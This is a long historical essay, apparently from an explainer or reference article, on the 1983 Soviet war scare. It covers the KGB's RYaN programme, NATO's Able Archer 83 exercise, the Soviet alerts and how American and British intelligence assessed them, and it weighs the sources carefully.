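Miles concludes that Soviet leaders would not have relied on such an unfinished system to decide whether to strike first. His evidence is convincing about the computer but bears less on the manual reporting, because a station chief could send Kryuchkov an alarming telegram without a computer. Because the system was unfinished, headquarters also had no settled method for discounting signs with a common cause, which may have made matters worse. RYaN's files alone cannot show whether any of these reports frightened the leadership in November 1983.

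Several insiders had little faith in the programme. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called it "a burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs, but added that such orders, like any others, were not open to discussion. Accordingly, in August 1984 he promised to revise his own service's list in strict agreement with Moscow's. Vadim Zagladin, a senior official in the Soviet party's international department, wrote in 1985 that American computers had frequently mistaken flocks of geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks. He thought the Soviet government should be equally wary of any such system built by its own scientists.

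Jones and colleagues credit Wolf with another sceptical remark, a jibe at Soviet computing that such projects were in danger of never being carried out. But in the Stasi note, Shapkin of the KGB says this as a warning from Soviet experience, after his hosts have shown him their computers. The remark is stronger evidence for Miles's case if it came from Shapkin, because he was in Berlin to promote RYaN.

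The programme outlasted the tension that produced it. Bulgarian officers were still monitoring the indicators in June 1987, according to Unredacted, and East German documents record the work until 1990. The KGB closed the programme in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

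## What happened during Able Archer 83?

Able Archer 83 was the last exercise in Autumn Forge, a series of war games that NATO held across Europe every autumn. The 1983 series included more than twenty exercises on land, at sea and in the air. The biggest was Reforger ("return of forces to Germany"), in which the United States practised rushing an army across the Atlantic. According to air force records that Jones collected, transport aircraft brought 16,044 American soldiers to Europe for Reforger, crossing in radio silence over eight days. Across the whole series, they flew about 170 missions and carried some 19,000 soldiers and 1,500 tons of cargo. Jones describes the entire airlift as radio-silent, but the air force magazine he draws on reported silence only for the Reforger crossings.

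The new arrivals joined Dutch, West German, British and Canadian troops in a mock land war involving about 40,000 people. Miles cites a much higher figure of 250,000, which the East German defence minister gave his leader and which presumably covered more of the autumn's manoeuvres. That was down from 410,000 in earlier years. The airlift was public. This was the fifteenth Reforger, and 27 observers attended under the 1975 Helsinki accords, in which East and West had agreed to give notice of large manoeuvres.

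Able Archer was only a command-post exercise, but its script continued the war that the Reforger troops had acted out. An air force historian wrote that it "culminated" those live exercises. Transport missions went on until 15 November, so many of the extra American troops were probably still in Europe during it. Jones therefore objects to treating Able Archer as a standalone paper exercise. Miles points out that Czechoslovak and East German military intelligence distinguished it from the live exercises.

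### The war in the script

NATO's planners called their own side Blue and the Warsaw Pact Orange. The players worked at SHAPE, the Belgian headquarters of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and at the lower headquarters he would direct in a war. His deputy, British Air Chief Marshal Peter Terry, played the commander. Small teams from the American Joint Chiefs of Staff and the British Ministry of Defence answered his requests on behalf of their governments.

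NATO needed the practice that Able Archer 83 offered. During Wintex-Cimex, a NATO exercise in March 1983, the alliance's equipment had rejected 251 of the 522 teletype messages that the Pentagon sent to NATO headquarters. A review afterwards warned that American nuclear play had "caused confusion".

Gregory Pedlow, SHAPE's chief historian, summarised the 1983 scenario from files that are still secret, and Jones published the summary. Orange represents the Warsaw Pact and Blue represents NATO. After a change of leadership, Orange resents Blue's gains in the Persian Gulf. Miles's account also includes proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen. Orange then invades Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and the war reaches the rest of NATO's front in November. The table follows Pedlow's timetable.

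| Date | Events in the script |
|---|---|
| 4 November | Orange attacks in every region of NATO's European command. Blue declares a general alert. |
| 6 November | Orange uses chemical weapons, and by the end of the day has used them in every region. |
| 7 November | The players take over. With Orange advancing, the supreme commander asks for political guidance on nuclear weapons. |
| 8 November | In the morning he asks to use a limited number against fixed targets in Eastern Europe. The teams playing the governments agree in the evening. |
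| 9 November | Blue carries out the strike in the morning. Orange keeps attacking, and late in the day the commander asks for a second strike. |
| 10 November | The teams approve it in the afternoon. |
| 11 November | Blue carries out the second strike in the morning, and the exercise ends on schedule. |

Miles tells parts of this differently. He says Orange used chemical weapons from 4 November, and he describes the last strike as an all-out attack into the heart of Warsaw Pact territory. Pedlow's dates are safer to rely on because he worked from SHAPE's own files. The size of the last strike is less certain, because Pedlow writes only of "follow-on use". The American air force noted that the supreme commander had decided before the exercise to reduce the level of the nuclear exchange, which makes an all-out attack less likely.

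According to the air force's after-action report, officers at lower levels of command planned B-52 and fighter attacks on two Bulgarian airfields and sent F-111 bombers to the Crimea, all on paper. Because Orange was using chemical weapons in the scenario, some of them actually put on helmets, gas masks and protective suits and moved to an alternate headquarters in a West German barracks. On the last day they "launched for survival" eight imaginary tanker aircraft from Britain, probably to save them from an Orange nuclear attack.

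### Why the sources disagree on the dates

Pedlow and the US Air Force both date the exercise to 7–11 November, but other sources start it earlier. A British summary from March 1984, reprinted by the State Department's historians in the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, gives 2–11 November. Gordievsky, the KGB officer who spied for Britain, also named 2 November. Leonard Perroots (1989), who ran intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise, recalled in *End of Tour Report Addendum* that it began on the morning of 3 November. He wrote this account five years later, as he retired.

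The earlier dates probably refer to the run-up to the exercise. In the scenario, war broke out on 4 November, three days before the exercise began. The British summary also mentions messages sent before the exercise that moved NATO forces, in theory, from normal readiness to general alert. No published source dates those messages, but they would explain why Perroots remembered NATO moving almost immediately to "State Orange", one of its alert stages. A Soviet listener could therefore have picked up Able Archer traffic several days before 7 November. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the Soviets expected the exercise between 3 and 11 November.

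### What was new in 1983

Warsaw Pact intelligence had already written reports on the 1980 and 1981 versions of Able Archer. A foreign listener could have noticed two changes in 1983. First, according to the British summary, NATO had "substantially changed" the procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more messages to subordinate units. Second, the exercise simulated a rise through the alert phases, whereas in earlier years the script had put NATO forces at general alert from the beginning.

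The President's board also lists both changes, but its wording is so close to the British summary's that it probably drew on the same material. The two accounts should count as one source. Researchers cannot yet check the original. The National Security Archive (2025) asked the Reagan Library for it and learned that the request would join a queue of about 6,000.

Pedlow and the air force both describe the shift to an alternate headquarters, so it certainly happened. Jones lists it among the features that set 1983 apart from "routine" exercises, but the passages he quotes do not show that earlier Able Archers had left it out. He also counts the airlift as new, although American troops had flown to Germany for fourteen earlier Reforgers.

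The air force's after-action report of 1 December 1983 describes the slips of the tongue about bombers. Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's long-range bombers, had sent nine officers to advise on using B-52s in the conventional fighting. Players repeatedly called the B-52 sorties "strikes", a word that implied nuclear weapons, though they corrected themselves in most cases. The report expresses concern about what an outsider might conclude from the same mistake on an insecure line, but gives no sign that Soviet intelligence had overheard one.

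Other changes made the exercise milder. According to an American air force history, it included a newly developed conventional build-up. Pedlow writes that there was "less nuclear play than in previous years" because the script began at a low level of crisis. An observer who knew only that NATO had changed its nuclear procedures could easily have assumed the opposite.

Some equipment did move. Jones and colleagues highlight the board's finding that American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. This is surprising in a command-post exercise, but it may have been part of local tests that American air bases, including Ramstein in West Germany, were holding at the same time. In these tests, crews pretended to prepare combat aircraft for war. Perroots mentions the tests but not the dummy warheads. Miles adds that NATO sent Pershing 1A missiles to their dispersal sites.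 These missiles had less than half the range of the new Pershing II and could not have reached Moscow.

Later accounts added other details, which have much weaker support. The best known is the claim that the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, took part. Miles checked her engagement diary for 7–11 November and found two days of talks in Bonn with the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and meetings in London with Canada's prime minister and the American deputy secretary of state. Pedlow writes that no national leader took part and that NATO never planned for one to, though Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later claimed credit for keeping senior Americans out.

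Several authors also write that new codes suddenly left the Soviets unable to follow NATO's messages. The British summary mentions new formats, which is a smaller change. Geli Batenin, who served on the Soviet General Staff, recalled that the Soviets listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order.

### What the Soviet forces did

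Soviet intelligence watched Able Archer every year, and a few garrisons usually raised their readiness, but the 1983 reaction was larger. According to the President's board, Soviet, East German, Czechoslovak and Polish units began focusing on the exercise on 1 November. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years, including some over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas. Perroots noticed that Soviet intercept units had not returned to barracks after covering the rest of Autumn Forge.

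On 8 or 9 November, KGB headquarters reportedly sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. Jones notes that there was no such alert. The evidence for the telegram is weaker than the evidence for the flights, because it comes from Gordievsky's memory and no copy has surfaced. Miles also counts against the story the fact that KGB officers at the Washington embassy did not remember the telegram, but this is weak evidence if Moscow sent it only to Western Europe.

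The best-documented military step is the alert of Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany, which began at 19:00 GMT on 2 November. Perroots learned of it on 5 November from a report by the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Extra staff were to keep the command posts running around the clock. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and hold it at 30 minutes' notice to "destroy first-line enemy targets". Perroots calculated that at least 108 aircraft were on alert if every regiment obeyed, but nobody counted the planes.

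A squadron at Neuruppin asked to leave off its radar-jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never carried before, which was therefore probably the one meant for war. They did not specify whether it included nuclear weapons.

A second intercept report, dated 2 December, covered the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland. Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet air forces, had put all its units on alert, which "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". American intelligence agencies also mentioned the "readying of nuclear strike forces" in their joint estimate of May 1984, probably based on the same intercepts. The word "preparations" does not show how far the crews went. The board reported that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units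 that would deliver them, but no declassified passage establishes that anyone loaded these weapons onto aircraft.

Outsiders still know the two intercept reports mainly through Perroots's account. The State Department published it in 2021 and removed it from its online history in 2025, after the courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original. Perroots wrote partly from memory and gave the wrong date for the start of the exercise. But the American intelligence officials who answered him had reason to correct any exaggeration, and they confirmed that air units in Poland and East Germany had gone on high alert. In the same memorandum, which Foreign Relations of the United States also printed, they said that no other Soviet strategic forces had done so.

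Miles found some evidence that they were mistaken on that last point. In a 2007 interview, a former Soviet officer recalled that some intercontinental missile units had raised their readiness and practised launches. Their commanders told the crews it was for the 7 November holiday, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. By this account, the units never came close to the readiness required for war.

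The table sets out the main military steps.

| Step | Date | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter-bombers in East Germany go on alert, some armed and at 30 minutes' notice | From the evening of 2 November | Perroots, from an intercept report of 4 November | High for the alert, lower for the number of aircraft |
| The 4th Air Army in Poland goes on alert and prepares to use nuclear weapons | Early November | Perroots, from an intercept report of 2 December | High for the alert, moderate for the nuclear preparations |
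| Helicopters take nuclear weapons to delivery units | Early November; exact date censored | The President's board, in Foreign Relations of the United States | Moderate, because the evidence behind it is secret |
| Air units stop flying, except for intelligence missions | 4–10 November | The President's board; Perroots has it starting a day earlier | High |
| Armed fighters stand on air-defence alert at a base in East Germany | About 9 November | Perroots, from overhead photographs | High |
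| Some intercontinental missile units raise readiness and practise launches | Around 7 November | Miles, from an interview in 2007 | Low to moderate, because it rests on one man's memory |

Soviet pilots would have flown little on some of the days from 4 to 10 November anyway, because the period included a weekend and the holiday that followed on the Monday. But at least three of the seven days were ordinary working days, and Perroots describes the suspension of flights as a secret order. The holiday also makes a planned Soviet drill less likely. In a minute prepared for British ministers in 1984 and released as *Soviet Union* (2013), an official observed that the response did not seem to be part of the Soviet exercise programme and that it "took place over a major Soviet holiday".

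It is uncertain how widely the alert spread. The board wrote that about a third of Soviet air force units took similar measures, but censors have blacked out the words that followed, so that figure may cover only one region. The board also discussed a possible "force-wide" alert in a passage that remains partly secret. But American intelligence detected no large-scale Warsaw Pact preparations for war, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then first deputy chief of the General Staff, later denied that there had been a general alert.

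The sources also disagree about when the alert ended. The board gives 11 November, the day Soviet air units in East Germany went back to normal flight training. Miles gives 9 November, the day Blue first used nuclear weapons in the script. He relies on later studies and a 2007 interview with Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. 11 November is the better date for the air units, because American intelligence recorded the date of their return to flying at the time. Esin may have been thinking of the missile forces, or Moscow may have cancelled the alert on 9 November and the squadrons needed two days to return to routine. Only the Soviet orders could settle the matter, and nobody has published them.

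## How did Western intelligence read the Soviet reaction?

Leonard Perroots, the air force intelligence chief at Ramstein, had to judge the Soviet alert before anyone in Washington had studied it. On the morning of 5 November, he read the intercept report on the fighter-bombers in East Germany, whose alert had begun more than two days earlier. After talking it over with his air analysts, he told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was unusual and probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because he saw "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture".

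He had ordinary grounds for this advice. He sensed no unusual tension in Europe, and he knew that the Soviets always listened hard to NATO's practice messages about nuclear release. The alert concerned him, but not overly so, according to Jones and Hoffman (2021), in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets*. Much of what might have changed his mind reached him later:

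| What Perroots did not know on 5 November | When American intelligence learned it |
|---|---|
| Soviet air units facing central Europe had secretly stopped routine flying | About a week after it began |
| The Soviet air army in Poland was also on alert and preparing nuclear weapons for use | 2 December 1983 |
| The KGB had told its stations to look for a surprise attack | By 1984, with fuller details in 1985 |
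| Analysts in Moscow expected the West to attack from State Orange, the alert stage that NATO was simulating | 1985, from Oleg Gordievsky |

Some of the delay was technical. The source of the Polish intercept could not deliver its material quickly, and the most sensitive class of intercepts did not go electronically to Börfink, the centre where the air force combined its intelligence. Perroots had that fixed afterwards. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also found that analysts had a dangerous habit of assuming a Soviet unit's readiness had not changed when they had no information about it.

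For six months Perroots raised the subject with anyone cleared to hear it. He suggested moving the exercise away from the 7 November holiday, because the holiday would always be an innocent explanation for Soviet aircraft staying on the ground. He later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known everything in November.

### What a matching alert might have set off

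If Perroots had recommended an alert, Minter could have ordered one on his own authority, according to *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, the CIA's later reply to Perroots. An alert would have led crews who had only been rehearsing at Ramstein and other bases to arm their aircraft for real, while Soviet planes and listening posts watched closely. To Soviet commanders, the rehearsal would have seemed to turn into real preparation for an attack. In Warsaw Pact exercises, the board noted, NATO always attacked from a large training manoeuvre before reaching full readiness, so Soviet officers had practised against this sequence.

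The Soviets would probably have responded with a wider alert, with more squadrons armed and perhaps missile units as well. Since January 1983 they had also had a new readiness condition for a surprise attack already in progress. Commanders could declare it from any stage of alert, and it included dispersing forces and preparing to launch them. American intelligence would have noticed at least some of this, and Minter would have felt he had been right to arm his aircraft.

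Each side could easily have forgotten its own part in the sequence. In an example with invented numbers, a Soviet analyst puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, then learns that NATO has armed its aircraft. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of this happening before a real attack and a 2 per cent chance in an ordinary exercise. The likelihood ratio is 45, so his estimate rises to about 31 per cent. But the Soviets had armed their aircraft first, so he should ask how often a peaceful NATO would respond by arming its own. If it would do so half the time, the ratio falls to 1.8 and his estimate stays below 2 per cent. He could make that correction only if he knew about the Soviet alert, and Gordievsky, the second-ranking KGB officer in London, never heard of it.

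There is no evidence that this sequence would have ended in nuclear war. The exercise had less than a week to run, and the board believed that probably no more than three political leaders could authorise Soviet nuclear weapons. Perroots did not know whether war was "a possibility at all". The early steps are more plausible. The CIA officials who answered Perroots conceded little else, but they recognised that another officer might have recommended an alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

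### The British warning

American analysts had an explanation for Soviet behaviour before the British raised the alarm. On 22 December 1983 Grey Hodnett, of the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis, wrote a memorandum on Soviet thinking about armed confrontation. The board recounts that American analysts saw signs of emotion and even paranoia, but thought Moscow was worried about the strategic balance five to ten years ahead, not about an attack in the near future. They doubted that "sudden swells of fear or anger" drove Soviet policy. They also saw good reasons for Soviet leaders to exaggerate, such as helping the West European peace movement and making Reagan look like a warmonger. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the White House staff, took much the same view in January 1984, according to Foreign Relations of the United States.

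Gordievsky told British intelligence about what he saw as Soviet paranoia over an American first strike, and he could report what KGB headquarters was asking for. But he knew nothing of the military alert, as Perroots stressed twice. The intercepts showed armed aircraft but not why they were armed, so analysts had to combine the two sources. Gordievsky's testimony was also awkward for those who took the alarm seriously, because he himself had never believed that the West would attack. In his 1985 debriefing he even wondered whether the whole scare had been a ploy in Soviet internal politics.

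By March 1984 the British had raised the matter with Washington. Censors have removed most of the board's account of what the British sent, but left the part that describes its poor reception. British officials were themselves divided, and some defence officials were also sceptical, but the Foreign Office was sure that something was wrong. Its ambassador, Oliver Wright, took the case to Lawrence Eagleburger, the State Department's under-secretary for political affairs.

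The meeting went badly for the British. An officer from the State Department's intelligence bureau had given Eagleburger a sceptical briefing meant, in the officer's words, to "discourage the British". Wright was not entirely clear about the events, and the aide who knew them best was out of the country. Some Americans suspected that the Foreign Office wanted an excuse to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles. The suspicion was reasonable, but it had no bearing on whether the report was true.

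In a December 1988 conversation, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, described how the president had responded to reports of Soviet fear. According to a memorandum of the conversation in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, he and Reagan discussed Soviet anxieties several times in 1983 and 1984. Reagan thought the Soviets might be "paranoid in strange ways we could not let bother us". If they were instead faking fear to intimidate Washington, he thought he had even more reason to ignore them.

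Both possibilities led Reagan to do nothing, which is odd, because a frightened nuclear power is more likely to misread an exercise, and real paranoia would have been a reason to take more care. McFarlane was speaking some five years after the events, rebutting a claim that Gordievsky had changed Reagan's policy. The National Security Archive contrasts his account with Reagan's diary for 18 November 1983, in which Reagan is more sympathetic to Soviet fears. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) uses McFarlane's account to balance those of Perroots and Gordievsky. His memory is good evidence of the mood in the White House, but he had no special knowledge of the Kremlin's.

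### The estimates of 1984

In May 1984, six months after the exercise, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint judgment, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984). It was a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE), a type of report reserved for urgent questions. In a covering note, *SNIE (Sanitized)*, Meyer (1984), the vice-chairman of the National Intelligence Council, called it "our first Community product" on the recent flurry of Soviet activity.

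Able Archer was a small part of what the agencies studied. They were mainly trying to explain what the Soviets had done since November 1983: a major naval exercise in the Norwegian Sea, an unprecedented number of SS-20 launches, the dispersal of missile submarines at sea, new demands about the air corridors to Berlin, preparations for air operations in Afghanistan, and shrill talk of nuclear war. The agencies asked whether this activity reflected an abnormal fear of war, an aggressive plan or some other purpose.

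| Possible explanation | The agencies' answer |
|---|---|
| Moscow wanted to influence Western voters and leaders, and to justify sacrifices at home | Accepted as the main purpose of the war talk |
| American weapons, exercises and reconnaissance had provoked Soviet concern | Accepted in part: new deployments answered NATO's missiles, but not a fear of imminent attack |
| Moscow was getting the West used to high activity in order to hide its own attack | Rejected, because the Soviets could not have hidden the supplies and other preparations |
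| A weak leader had let the armed forces or a hard-line faction take over | Rejected, because the Politburo still decided by consensus |
| Soviet leaders feared an attack in the near future | "Conceivable", but with a very low probability |

In the estimate's best-known sentence, the agencies denied that Soviet leaders perceived "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Their main reasons were that they had seen no force-wide combat readiness and that Soviet diplomatic messages sounded neither fearful nor belligerent. They also pointed to Soviet restraint. In January Moscow had told its ships in the eastern Mediterranean to keep away from American ones, and in March it did nothing after a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua. Most of the exercises fitted plans that Soviet staffs had drawn up months or years earlier.

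The agencies conceded that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was somewhat greater than usual. But they thought Moscow would have alerted far more than selected air units if it had believed an attack was possible.

The agencies' argument was better than its later reputation. They were describing Soviet thinking "as of now", in May 1984, when the war propaganda had already begun to fade. They also thought it quite possible that propaganda had spread anxiety through the Soviet armed forces and security services. They said they knew too little about the political leadership's outlook, how the Kremlin made decisions, and how the Soviets interpreted American exercises and reconnaissance. They still declared themselves confident of their answer, although these gaps covered nearly the whole question.

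The State Department asked for a version that it could share with NATO governments. Jones and colleagues found that this version left out every reference to Able Archer, so the countries that took part in the exercise did not learn from it how the Soviets had responded.

A month later William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent Reagan a different assessment by his National Warning Staff. It described a "stunning array of indicators". Soviet authorities had stopped sending military trucks to help with the harvest, delayed troop rotations, called up more reservists and switched some factories from tractors to tanks. Casey advised the president to separate bluster from actions that required large sacrifices. He argued that the Soviets were accepting unhappy consumers and soldiers, which lent "a dimension of genuineness" to their expressions of concern.

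Casey treated the Soviet measures as credible evidence of fear because they took effort and resources. They were harder to fake than a speech, but a government that planned to attack would also have built tanks and called up reservists. The measures therefore showed that Moscow was serious, but not whether it feared an attack or was planning one. Casey himself described a pattern of growing aggressiveness. The board learned from McFarlane that Reagan found the events "really scary", though McFarlane was less convinced and asked for a new estimate.

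In an assessment completed in August, the agencies repeated, in almost the same words, their conclusion that the unusual activities were in line with long-standing plans. At least one of their explanations did not hold up. They had attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a single exercise, but the posts stayed in operation long after the exercise ended.

### Perroots returns to the subject

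Gordievsky's escape from Moscow in July 1985 reopened the question. He gave the British a fuller account with documents from KGB headquarters, and a few American officials received a version in October. Perroots, who became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency around then, was immediately interested in the account of the KGB's orders.

Over the next three years American estimates moved back and forth. In July 1985 analysts strongly doubted that the Soviets had meant their secret orders to reach Western intelligence, which weakened the theory that the whole scare was staged for foreign audiences. In another estimate, in December 1987, analysts judged that Soviet leaders on the whole had not believed in a surprise attack in peacetime. In 1988 the agencies accepted the reports about RYaN as reliable and traced the programme to high-level political concern, but they put this in a tightly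 restricted annex. A more widely read estimate that December repeated the old doubts.

When Perroots retired in January 1989, he sent his memorandum to the director of central intelligence and the president's board. He complained that the intelligence community had "never really closed with" the problem. Officials kept saying that they would have detected more if the alert had been real. Perroots thought this might be "whistling through the graveyard", because they might not have looked hard or widely enough.

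The CIA officials who replied called the Soviet alert "a worrisome episode" but found nothing in Perroots's memorandum to change their strategic judgments. They thought he had exposed the old practical problem of getting faster and better assessments from Washington to commanders in Europe. They also offered other reasons for the Soviet behaviour. Andropov might have stirred up fear of the West to win the support of the armed forces, and some analysts thought Moscow had wanted the Americans to notice.

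Fritz Ermarth passed this reply to the director. He had written the May 1984 estimate as the CIA's national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, and now he chaired the National Intelligence Council. He thought that "the failing here was not grave". The reply puzzled the board. It claimed that the estimates of 1984 and 1988 had reached the same broad conclusions, although the first had dismissed the scare and the second had accepted it. It also claimed that the 1984 estimates had taken account of the deaths of three Soviet leaders, although the third, Konstantin Chernenko, died seven months after the August estimate.

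The board, which Anne Armstrong chaired, spent a year on its own inquiry. Its staff read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. In February 1990 the board warned President George H. W. Bush that in 1983 Washington might unwittingly have put its dealings with Moscow on "a hair trigger". It said Reagan had received assessments that "understated the risks". It believed that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack, and that Perroots and his colleagues had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

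The board drew strong conclusions from incomplete evidence. It called its history of the scare a plausible interpretation rather than the last word, and it urged the government to question Soviet and East European officials while it could. It did not systematically compare American military movements with Soviet ones. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) also fairly objects to the board's statement that Able Archer included live mobilisation. The board relied on what people had told it about aircraft with dummy warheads, and it gave no dates to show that this happened during the exercise.

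### The board's criticisms and the analysts' defence

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival shares your view of the world and of yourself. The board thought American analysts had made this mistake by assuming that the Kremlin knew, as they did, that the United States would not start a war. McFarlane's testimony fits this criticism well. He found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. He also asked why they had not raised such a fear through diplomatic channels. That was a fair question, though the board noted that Soviet officials had shunned an emissary Reagan sent to Moscow.

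The charge of mirror-imaging fits the May estimate less well. The estimate considered whether Soviet leaders were projecting their own military doctrine onto the United States, including the value of surprise and the use of exercises to hide an attack. This was an accurate description of mirror-imaging on the Soviet side. The estimate rejected the idea because of how Soviet forces and diplomats were behaving, not simply because American analysts knew that Washington was not planning an attack. If the estimate was mistaken, it was in reading too much into that behaviour.

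The board also objected to the way analysts used the word "propaganda". Soviet speeches about the danger of war were plainly meant to influence Western voters, but the board found that they probably also matched what senior officials were telling each other in secret. A government can be afraid and also use its fear for political ends, so the first two explanations in the title of Fischer's article, *Threat Perception, Scare Tactic, or False Alarm?*, are compatible.

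American officials heard this argument at the time. The CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* describes a warning meeting at which most participants compared the current war talk to Soviet campaigns of the 1920s and the early Cold War, which they thought had been mainly manipulation. One participant strongly disagreed and also disputed their reading of the earlier scares. The analysts' best defence is that they reported serious Soviet concern about the American build-up and denied only that Soviet leaders expected an attack soon.

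Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis during the scare, later took a position between the two. "I don't think the Soviets were crying wolf," he wrote, in a passage the National Security Archive quotes. He thought they might not have expected an imminent attack in November 1983 but had considered the situation very dangerous. If he is right, the agencies could have answered their question about imminent war correctly and still given Reagan too reassuring a picture.

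American warning systems posed another difficulty because they were built to detect a coming Soviet attack. They tracked large movements of troops and supplies, and gave at most one or two months' notice. Officials confirmed to the board that the technical systems were not tuned to slower changes in the economy and civil defence. A government that feared an attack might avoid large movements so as not to provoke it. Some intelligence officers told the board that the West could have been watching this kind of cautious defensive effort in November 1983. If so, the partial alert was poor evidence that Soviet leaders were calm, because frightened but cautious leaders would also have ordered one.

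Ermarth argued that the CIA knew a great deal about how the Soviet armed forces planned to go to war, and so could tell real preparations from sabre-rattling. This is a strong argument against the idea that a massive Soviet offensive was under way. It is weaker on whether Soviet leaders were afraid, because the agencies had never specified what defensive steps they would expect from a frightened Kremlin. They had also missed the halt in flying for about a week.

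Agencies held separate pieces of evidence and did not compare them. The FBI had noticed Soviet and Czechoslovak officers hunting for American war plans, but the joint assessments did not include this. No one connected what double agents were learning about the new Soviet orders to the list of key warning signs. The FBI also noted that some American-controlled double agents had given Moscow material that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack. Analysts of Soviet behaviour often did not know what American forces had been doing nearby. The national intelligence officer for warning thought the August draft was too categorical, but procedure kept that objection out of the estimate.

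The May estimate acknowledged that nobody had made a detailed comparison of American and Soviet movements. In their defense, the analysts did not control the secrecy rules. Benjamin Fischer later criticized the board in *Scolding Intelligence*, and the board was open to the charge of hindsight, since it conceded that some of its confidence came from information that nobody in Washington had in 1984. But Washington already knew by then about the KGB's orders, similar Czechoslovak orders, and missile submarines on shorter notice to fire. Casey had drawn much of this together in his June memorandum.

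The board cared most about how the agencies had reached a single firm conclusion. It wanted them to set out each serious explanation with two weights, its probability and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
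| Propaganda to slow the American build-up | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| A power struggle in the Kremlin | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Real fear of an American first strike | 10% | 100 | 10 |

Fear is the least likely explanation here, but it deserves the most attention. A president who saw such a table might still have deployed the Pershing IIs, since giving them up would have been a major concession if the Soviets were only pretending to be afraid. He could have made a much smaller concession by changing the date of an exercise or calling off a naval probe.

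The method shares a weakness with RYaN. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a very unlikely danger tops the list, and analysts have a strong reason to keep reporting it. The board tried to guard against this by asking for rough odds, such as "two to one", alongside each explanation, but it did not explain how analysts who knew so little about the Politburo should estimate them.

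## Did Soviet leaders really expect an attack?

Historians of the war scare often disagree because they are answering different questions. A Soviet marshal could believe that the arms race was leading to war without expecting NATO to attack that week. An air force commander could arm a squadron as a precaution, and the Politburo might never hear of it. The table separates four claims, from weakest to strongest.

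| Claim | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Soviet leaders feared that relations were drifting towards war | Strongly; most sceptics accept it |
| Some commanders thought the exercise might be cover for an attack | Fairly well, as a risk they guarded against rather than something they expected |
| The political leadership expected an attack in November 1983 | Poorly, though the most important records are closed |
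| The leadership considered striking first | No direct evidence |

Nate Jones, who collected many of the American documents, has made the fullest case that Soviet leaders were alarmed. In a 2016 book he argued that Moscow, fearing Able Archer 83 "was not just a war game", was preparing for a real surprise attack by NATO. He relies on the Soviet alert, the KGB's orders to its stations, Oleg Gordievsky's testimony and the conclusions of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. His main opponents are Simon Miles, Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny, Raymond Garthoff and Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. They think Soviet leaders never mistook the exercise for an attack.

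Miles observes that the scholars who make most use of Eastern archives are also the least alarmed about the war scare. But most of the open Eastern archives belong to Moscow's former allies, so they mainly hold what Moscow chose to tell those allies. Jones's evidence is also limited, because nearly all the documents in his book are Western.

Jones and Barrass argued about this in letters to the journal *Survival*, reprinted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017). Barrass had proposed that historians should trust what people said at the time over what they said later. Jones replied that this rule supported the view that the Soviets were alarmed, because by spring 1984 some British intelligence officers were already describing "an unprecedented Soviet reaction". The rule is sound, but those officers were in London, so their descriptions are not direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought. In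 *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) praises Miles's work as "nuclear history at its best" and warns that even a high-level American assessment can be wrong about what foreign leaders were thinking. The best evidence would be what Soviet leaders told each other in 1983, but very little of that is open to researchers.

### Fear of where events were heading

Andropov often spoke of war in the year before Able Archer 83. In January 1983 he told the Warsaw Pact's leaders that it was hard to distinguish American blackmail from "a genuine readiness to take the final step". That month he told Hans-Jochen Vogel, the Social Democratic candidate for West German chancellor, that the man at the nuclear button could be "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict". In June he alluded to nuclear war four times in his opening statement to Averell Harriman, America's wartime ambassador in Moscow. According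 to records published by the National Security Archive, Harriman came away thinking that Andropov had "a real worry" about war through miscalculation.

Andropov had an obvious reason to frighten these Western visitors, since Vogel might soon have had to decide whether to accept the American missiles. Andropov's private remarks to an ally are better evidence of what he believed. In July 1981, while he still ran the KGB, he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that Washington was getting ready for war but was "not willing to start a war". He said the Americans were not building factories and palaces to destroy them, and that they wanted enough superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without fighting.

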